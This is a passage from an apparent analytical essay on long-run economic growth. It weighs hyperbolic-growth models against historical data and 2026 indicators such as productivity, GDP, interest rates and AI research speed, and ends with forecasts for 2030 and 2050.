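The old feedback depended on richer societies having more people. Over the last two centuries, country after country has gone through the demographic transition, in which death rates fall first and birth rates later. Worldwide, the average number of births per woman fell from 5.0 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s. One leading explanation, which Roodman takes from the economist Oded Galor, is that new technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

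The order of the two changes helps to explain why growth was first faster than the curve implied and then slower. When medicine, sanitation and food supplies improved, death rates dropped while birth rates were still high. World population growth rose to a peak of 2.1% in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Growth in world output fell by 1.4 percentage points between 1950–1973 and 1990–2019. Slower population growth directly accounts for a little under half of that fall, and slower growth in income per person accounts for the rest. Several countries, such as Japan, had grown rapidly after the war because they were catching up with richer ones, and that growth couldn't last.

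Slower population growth also reduces the supply of ideas. A richer society can spend more on research, but wages rise with income, so a given share of output still hires about the same share of the workforce. Without more people, it can add researchers only by moving workers out of other jobs or training more people to do research.

The demographic transition is a better explanation for why growth stopped accelerating than for why US growth was so steady. Roodman notes that standard models produce constant growth only if some input grows at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. The natural candidate is population, but US population growth fell fourfold while growth in income per person barely changed. In Jones's accounting, a rising share of workers in research and more years of schooling made up for the slower population growth. These changes didn't have to offset the slowdown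 so evenly, so the steadiness may be partly a coincidence.

### How much the early data can support

Even the acceleration before the transition may not have followed a hyperbola. Garfinkel examined the evidence for growth before the industrial revolution, including archaeological data that he thought economists had not yet used, and concluded that most of the evidence was extremely unreliable. Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE, for example, seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Garfinkel found that the most reliable data sets were at least weakly inconsistent with a hyperbola. In his view, we can be confident only that growth rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution. He thinks a one-off transition explains this rise at least as well as a long-standing trend does.

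He was arguing against an exponent of one, which means a growth rate proportional to the size of the economy, so some of his evidence counts less against Roodman's 0.55. Roodman also tested for errors in the early figures. Lowering them all, with larger cuts to older figures, moved the singularity to 2050, and raising them moved it to 2043. The date therefore depends mostly on modern data. But this test shifts every early figure in the same direction, and it can't show whether growth rose smoothly or in jumps.

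A long reply to Garfinkel's essay accepts much of his criticism of the data but not his conclusion. It argues that discarding the unreliable figures for the years 1 to 1500 removes some of the evidence against continuous acceleration as well as one piece of evidence for it. It also argues that a history of three exponential phases needs more adjustable numbers than one noisy curve. After 1500, where the data are good, growth rose through several stages over more than four centuries, which three constant rates describe badly. The growth rates in the first table support this last point.

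Another commenter preferred to explain the record with jumps, because historians can name specific causes for them, such as farming. The first commenter replied that historians name too many causes for the industrial revolution, and that enough small jumps look like a continuous rise. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, a response to the same debate, calls the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with acceleration. That seems fair for the whole record, but the fit is most ambiguous in the early millennia, where evidence is most needed to show that the trend is long-standing.

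Output estimates add little independent evidence for those millennia. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth in De Long's data rises roughly in proportion to the size of the world economy. But De Long had no direct measure of early output, so he estimated income per person from the rate of population growth, using the relationship between the two in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. His output figures therefore largely repeat the pattern in the population figures.

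More recent population estimates also point to a break. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, fitted data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 in stages. Until about 3000 BCE, growth was roughly exponential, doubling the population every 1,900 years. It then accelerated slowly until about 1700, when the speed of growth roughly quadrupled. From 1700 to 2000 the population followed a hyperbola with a singularity in 2030, and since then it has fallen below that curve.

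On the slow curve before 1700, the population becomes infinite in the year 3130. Someone with perfect data in 1690 might therefore have expected this to happen 1,100 years later than the next three centuries of data implied. Yakovenko attributes the change to a faster curve to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels, which a forecaster could not have predicted from the earlier curve.

These newer estimates are less independent of the old ones than they look. The early figures come from a database called HYDE. Roodman examined a previous version and found that it relied on the same older sources, including McEvedy and Jones, and mainly filled in the gaps between their estimates. Smooth growth before 3000 BCE may reflect how the compilers filled those gaps. The break around 1700 is more credible, because the data are better and Roodman's model also does not predict the growth that followed.

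### Pause, plateau or decline

Researchers have interpreted the steady growth of recent decades in three ways. The most dramatic interpretation is that it is a pause in a longer acceleration. Roodman points out that growth has slowed before, such as between 200 and 500 CE, when world population didn't grow in his data. He notes that past slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation such as the European Enlightenment.

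But the present slowdown is long when measured by growth in output rather than in years. On a hyperbola, growth should rise each time output doubles, however many years that takes. World output rose by only about half in the first millennium, so the curve predicted little acceleration. Output has doubled three times since 1960, so with an exponent of 0.55, growth should have more than tripled. Instead, it fell from 4.9% in the 1960s to 3.5% in the 2010s. If this is a pause, it has already lasted through a large part of the growth that the curve was supposed to explain.

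Steady growth could also be a lasting new regime. The best evidence is the US record, where growth of about 2% has survived two world wars, a depression and the arrival of several major technologies. Roodman's data for France give some support too. Income per person there was almost the same in 1820 as in 1400, then rose about twentyfold by 2019, which looks more like a change of regime than the late part of a smooth curve. But nobody has a good explanation of what would keep growth at 2%. World population growth falls to 0.7% a year by 2100 even in the United Nations' high projection, as Roodman cites it, and the share of people in research can't rise forever.

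Those limits make a decline more likely. Jones's estimate of long-run US growth, about 0.3% a year, follows directly from them. Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run patterns of change, interprets the singularity date of such curves as a turning point after which development gradually slows. Yakovenko forecasts more exactly that world population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030. The figure of 8.3 billion for October 2026 is already slightly higher, though population counts differ between sources. A slowdown after a hyperbolic period is thus easier to predict than the level at which growth will stop.

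Roodman concludes more broadly that a system whose growth feeds on itself is unstable and could collapse as well as accelerate. In one of his simulations, output grows explosively until economic activity exhausts natural resources, then falls to zero. The simulation is a poor forecast because the simulated people don't respond to the shortage, but it shows that past acceleration doesn't rule out a collapse.

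Without a new source of research labour, a gradual decline in growth has the best theoretical support, although a century of steady US growth is a good reason not to expect it soon. The case for a new acceleration depends on machines supplying that labour. If they do, fast growth will follow whether or not medieval growth was hyperbolic.

### What the long trend says about dates

Growth can be slow for centuries and still follow an accelerating trend. With an exponent of 0.55, growth takes about 1,700 years to rise from 0.1% to 2%, but only 85 years to rise from 2% to 30%. An economist in 1600 could have pointed to many centuries of growth below 0.2% and wrongly concluded that growth would never reach 2%. Today, a long record of slow growth is likewise not enough to show that growth will stay slow.

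A stronger argument against imminent fast growth is that part of the feedback stopped working when population growth turned down. The 85-year figure assumes that the feedback still works at its old strength. If machines restored it to exactly that strength while the world economy was growing by 3% a year, growth would pass 4% after 15 years, 10% after 42 and 30% after about 55.

We have no reason to expect feedback through machines to be as strong as the historical feedback, though. The historical exponent describes a loop that ran through births, and a child takes about 20 years to become a worker. A company can copy an AI system in minutes, and a robot factory may take less than a year to build. The machine loop could therefore be much faster than the old one, but it could also be much weaker if essential tasks still need people. We can't tell which from data on societies without such machines,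 or whether the feedback has returned.

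## Checking current data for an acceleration

If machines have begun to restore the old feedback, the effect will take a long time to become clear in US growth data. Suppose annual growth normally varies around its average with a standard deviation of two percentage points, and an observer accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of missing a real change. Confirming a sudden, lasting rise from 2% to 3% would then take about 43 years. A rise to 4% would take about 11 years to confirm, and a rise to 10% less than one. Gradual acceleration is harder to detect, because growth on a hyperbolic path rises slowly at first. Other economic data might change sooner.

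### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for early signs of an acceleration in US data up to about 2015. In his model, firms produce output with labour and fast-improving "information capital", such as computers and software. If information capital can easily replace labour (an elasticity of substitution above one), it accounts for a growing share of production. Firms invest output in more information capital, so growth speeds up.

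In Nordhaus's simulation, the labour force is constant, information capital improves by 10% a year and the elasticity is 1.25. After about 70 years, growth is too fast to fit on the chart. Nordhaus uses "singularity" for growth above 20% a year, which the simulated economy reaches when capital's share of income passes 80%. The growth rate rises exponentially but stays finite at every date, so this is a Type I explosion, not a hyperbola. Wages are also growing by 200% a year in year 80, although capital by then takes nearly all income.

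He derived five tests from the model and added a sixth for errors in the statistics.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Elasticity close to one | Ambiguous | – |
| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative | – |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
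| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative | – |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Rising, mainly through intellectual property | Positive | More than 100 years away |
| Productivity surges outside the computer industry | No broad surge | Negative | – |

In his sixth test, Nordhaus responds to Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, who argued that the statistics miss much of what Silicon Valley produces. If statisticians underestimate how much computers have improved, a bank that buys those computers will seem to produce more from the same inputs, so the missing gains should appear as higher productivity in banking. Nordhaus found no such pattern.

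He also checked whether consumers shift their spending towards the goods whose prices fall fastest, which would give fast-improving industries more weight in total growth. Across 89 categories of US spending since 1929, consumers shifted slightly away from those goods, which lowered growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

Nordhaus got his two dates by extending past trends at a constant pace, which makes them too late if the process is accelerating. The negative results are also less informative than they look, because an economy could fail every test until machines suddenly became able to do most jobs.

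### How the series have moved since

Workers' share of income in US business outside farming fell to 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). By a broader measure, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) notes that 2026 could be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

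The first figure implies a capital share of 47.3%. At Nordhaus's pace of 0.47 points a year, that share would reach 80% in about 2096, so a decade of new data has barely changed his projected date.

Capital's share is an unreliable sign of an acceleration. It can rise because firms charge higher margins, and profit per unit of output at non-financial corporations rose by 18.7% over the latest four quarters. It can also stay low during an acceleration, as in Jones and Tonetti's middle scenario.

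Investment in information capital has grown much faster than Nordhaus's trend. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that the United States will spend an average of 3.6% of GDP a year on AI data centres and their power supply between 2025 and 2032. That is a larger share of GDP than it spent on canals, railways, electrification, highways or telecommunications during their booms. Computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of a typical site.

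Even so, total capital would not grow much faster than output. If the equipment loses 20% of its value each year and the buildings lose 3%, eight years of such spending would produce a stock worth about 0.17 years of output, compared with roughly three years for all capital. That would raise the capital-output ratio by about 6% over the eight years, and by less if other investment fell as a result. The rise would be larger in data corrected for quality, as Nordhaus's are, because chips keep improving.

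Productivity growth has only returned to about its long-run average. Output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and 2.2% since 1947. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that most of the pickup began before generative AI spread. They think AI's effect on total productivity is still small, but expect it to become large and lasting.

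### How many improvements an observer needs

An acceleration might be detectable in AI research progress before it appears in national statistics. Li and colleagues calculated how early it could be detected, using their model in which improvements arrive at random. An observer records the wait for each improvement and, after a fixed number of them, decides once whether they are arriving at a steady rate or faster and faster. The chance of error is at most 5% in either case.

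| Each improvement raises capability by | Improvements needed | Rise in capability by then | Average time until the decision | Share of the expected wait that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 3.6 times | 6.6 months | 60% |
| 10% | 30 | 17 times | 11.4 months | 33% |
| 100% (a doubling) | 9 | 512 times | 17.3 months | 9% |
| 900% (tenfold) | 5 | 100,000 times | 24.9 months | 1% |

The waits between improvements vary so much by chance that one short wait is only weak evidence of acceleration, so the observer has to collect many. If each improvement is small, many can arrive before progress has sped up much. With improvements of 1%, the observer can decide whether progress is accelerating when improvements are arriving only two-thirds faster than at the start, with about ten months left on average before the singularity. With doublings, improvements are already arriving 11 times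 as fast as at the start by the time the observer can decide, and less than two months remain.

Li and colleagues derive a rule for cases where each improvement speeds up the next by only a small amount. If that amount is an eighth as large, the observer needs to see four times as many improvements before deciding. Together, those improvements add up to only half the total acceleration (4 × 1/8 = 1/2), so the observer decides at an earlier stage.

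Real observers would do worse, because the test assumes that they know the original pace and how much each improvement would speed up the next. Li and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that an observer who doesn't know the original pace needs about 1.6 times as many improvements. For doublings, that would mean about 14 improvements, with about 2% of the expected wait left. Repeating the test after every improvement would cause more false alarms. People outside an AI company also see only finished models and papers, not each improvement when it arrives.

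### AI research in 2026

The evaluation organisation METR measures an AI model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR reported that horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

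The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, written early in 2026, had already found that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. In continuous terms, the growth rate had doubled from 110% to 230% a year. If growth were hyperbolic, with a rate of 110% at the start of 2024 and 230% at the start of 2026, horizons would be doubling about every two months by November 2026. The measured doubling time of 3.6 months better fits a single step up to a faster, steady rate. The dates for the two rates are rough, and METR has changed its tasks, so the comparison can't rule out a slower acceleration.

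The post attributes the step to reinforcement learning. It predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning would make up a sizeable part of spending on computing power and could no longer grow as quickly. METR's November figure shows no such slowdown yet.

In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of the four measures it checked, at about the time reasoning models appeared. One steady trend best fitted the fourth measure, an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't focused their recent training on such conditions. If so, part of the acceleration in the other three measures comes from companies concentrating on certain kinds of task.

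A more basic objection is that most benchmarks only rank models. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that a higher score shows which model is better but not by how much, so scores can't show how fast models are improving. Stretching the top of a scale can make steady progress look hyperbolic without changing the order of the models. Time horizons are less exposed to this problem because they are measured in hours, which are a natural unit, but doubling from one hour to two may not be the same amount of progress as doubling from 20 to 40.

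Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, doesn't depend on a choice of tasks. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its base models, measured on OpenAI's own code. METR calculated from these data, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. The faster fall is the clearest sign of a change of pace, but the evidence comes from one company and less than a year of data. It also doesn't show whether AI researchers caused the change.

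Two other sources measure AI's contribution to research more directly. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In October, the success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Projects that need both kinds of work will be held back by the agents' lower success rate at writing that code.

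*TasteVal* (October 2026), by Jaffe and Sherburn, tests whether AI can choose good experiments. On eight open-ended research tasks, the model Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt at each task by any of 24 recruited experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the result holds for larger projects, a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold back AI research less than it does in some economic models. However, eight tasks are a small sample, and a fixed coding agent ran all the experiments.

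Together, these measures are good evidence that AI research sped up in 2026, but weaker evidence that the feedback is strong enough for hyperbolic growth. If progress and research input both double their pace, the returns to research *r* stay the same. Li and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 workdays per human workday by mid-August 2026. They caution that this does not measure effective research labour, partly because the company's computing power was growing too.

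### Output growth in 2026

US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). That is above the 4% mark, but it covers only three months. Output rose by about 1.1% during the quarter, and the annual rate is the growth that would result if that pace continued for a year.

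Growth varies too much from quarter to quarter for a single quarter to show a change in trend. The chart in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, shows growth of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth. The Bureau's first estimate for the latest quarter, published four weeks before the 4.3% figure, was 3.4%. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) compared that estimate with an average of 3.1% since 1947. Over the four quarters to the third quarter of 2026, nonfarm business output rose by 2.6% and output per hour by 2.4%.

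The data-centre boom has added surprisingly little to US GDP. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's large economic model to estimate what would have happened without it. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about one percentage point of that went on imports. Buying a foreign chip raises investment and imports by the same amount, so it leaves US GDP unchanged. After accounting for the other effects in the model, Furman estimated that the spending had raised GDP by about 0.3%.

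The accompanying rise in share prices made households richer, and their extra spending brought the total to about 0.6%. That is less than 0.3 percentage points of growth a year over the roughly two years since the boom began. Furman also calculates that if the boom and the gains in AI shares ended, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the next year.

These effects come from building and financing AI, and the simulation leaves out any productivity gain from using it. Furman thinks such gains have begun but calls the signs "debatable and not large". The imported chips count as output in the countries that make them, so US data understate the boom's direct effect on world output.

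There is little sign yet of a wider industrial acceleration. Factory construction would presumably be rising if the economy were about to start copying its own factories, but Furman reports that US spending on it, adjusted for costs, fell by 22% over the past year. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%.

### Why research can race ahead of output

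The evidence from research is compatible with that from the whole economy because a fast-growing activity adds little to total growth while it is small, as with self-reproducing machines. An industry worth 0.2% of GDP that doubled every year would first add more than two percentage points to growth in the fifth year.

AI also has to reach the firms that could use it. Carollo and colleagues find that adoption is growing rapidly, but most firms use AI only lightly or not at all. Even where workers use it heavily, the gain may depend on weak links and on whether the firm reorganises, as it did with electricity.

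Ordinary growth today is weak evidence against an approaching acceleration, because in Jones and Tonetti's calibration to past patterns, paths with and without a singularity look alike for 75 years. Fast AI research isn't strong evidence of an acceleration either, because most AI measures cover software and other work that a computer can check. They leave out physical work and jobs in which someone first has to decide what the task is.

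GDP also misses some important changes. A new proof adds nothing to output until someone uses it to make something people buy. Better health can be worth much more to people than it adds to GDP, and Conversable Economist suggests that gains in health and clean energy could matter more than AI's effect on growth. Harm can also come before faster growth. Jones points out that an attacker needs to damage only one of an economy's weak links, while speeding up growth requires improving nearly all of them.

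### What interest rates imply

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* that long-term interest rates reflect what people with money at stake expect to happen. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect AI to kill everyone. Borrowers must then offer them a higher return, so either belief should raise real interest rates (rates after inflation) well before AI changes the economy.

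The standard formula is:

real interest rate = impatience + *γ* × expected growth in consumption per person

Here *γ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If *γ* is one and impatience is 1% a year, growth of 2% implies a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 10% implies 11%. Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded roughly 2.5% in 2025. That fits ordinary growth and is far below what investors would demand if they were confident of transformative growth before the bonds matured.

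Yields can be low even when investors think fast growth is possible. Suppose they think growth may stay at 2% for ten years and then jump to 10% for the next twenty. With the values above, certainty about the jump would raise the 30-year yield from 3% to 8.3%. An even chance would raise it to 4.7%, and a 10% chance to only 3.3%. The effect is small because a fixed payment is worth little to people if everyone is rich, so the bond's price depends mainly on what the payment is worth if growth doesn't jump. Government borrowing or an ageing population could easily hide a change of 0.3 percentage points.

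Critics also doubt that bond prices reflect beliefs about AI in the way the formula assumes. Investors who expect AI to take their jobs might save more, which would lower rates. A trader who is sure markets are wrong may have to wait many years to profit. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) that long-term yields typically fell after major model releases in 2023 and 2024. In their simple model, this means investors lowered their growth forecasts or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, had become less likely.

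A rise in interest rates would also be hard to interpret now. Furman notes that the AI boom adds to demand while inflation is high, so the Federal Reserve has reason to raise rates even if nobody expects faster long-run growth. By his figures, the market value of seven companies central to the data-centre boom has more than tripled since ChatGPT appeared, while the rest of the US market has risen by about half. Investors evidently expect large profits from AI, but they could do so without expecting the whole economy to grow at 10%.

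### Forecasts for 2030 and 2050

Economists mostly expect little change by 2030. On Conversable Economist's reading, Jones expects AI's effect on growth to be modest for a decade or two, even if AI improves very quickly. Respondents to the older expert survey that Davidson cites were similarly cautious about growth over the whole century.

AI forecasters more often predict capabilities than economic growth. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Its members gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Nextgov/FCW reported the same month that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

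Turning such a forecast into a growth rate requires a model of the economy. The table below shows two of the earlier scenarios, shifted to start in 2027. All figures are approximate.

| Forecast or scenario | Growth in 2030 | Growth in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, past patterns continue | 2% | below 2.5% |
| Jones and Tonetti, every machine improves like computers from 2027 | just under 5% | 12% |
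| Davidson and colleagues, six-year scenario from the end of 2027 | 10% to 13% | after the singularity date |
| Bayesian Investor | – | at least 30%, reached by 2040 |

The figures for 2030 in the third row come from the simplified version of that scenario and assume no bottlenecks. With strong bottlenecks and no further automation, growth in 2030 could look ordinary. Robots are unlikely to change this by then, even if robot production matches Denain and Rivière's optimistic estimate.

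A forecast for 2050 depends much less on such delays. If machines could do almost every job by 2030, factories and firms would have 20 years to adjust, and growth would probably be far above 10% unless governments or scarce resources prevented it. Growth would therefore be near 2% in 2050 only if some important tasks still needed people or capable robots arrived much later than AI forecasters think. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy, which suggests that faster AI progress alone won't resolve the disagreement.

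### Indicators to watch

| Indicator | Recent figure | Possible sign of acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research tasks that AI performs, by field | 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks handed to OpenAI's agents | More than about 13% of all tasks in every field |
| Doubling time of METR's time horizons | 3.6 months | Keeps getting shorter |
| Share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | 1.7% on average since 1950 | 2.4% for growth of 4%, or 6.3% for growth of 10% |
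| Growth in output per hour over several years | 2.3% a year since 2019 | Stays above 4%, including outside the AI industry |
| Spending on factory construction | Down 22% in a year | Rises quickly together with power and robot production |
| Long-term real interest rates | About 2.5% in 2025 | Rise by several points for no other clear reason |

The first indicator should change earliest, because AI has to take over research tasks before it can speed up the rest of the economy. The 13% threshold comes from Davidson and colleagues' model and applies to AI's share of all the work in production and in each field of research. OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on tasks that people chose to give to its agents, and it covers only one company's AI research, so it can't be used directly in the model's explosion condition. AI's share of the work in chip research would be more informative, because automating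 chip research strengthens the model's feedback most.
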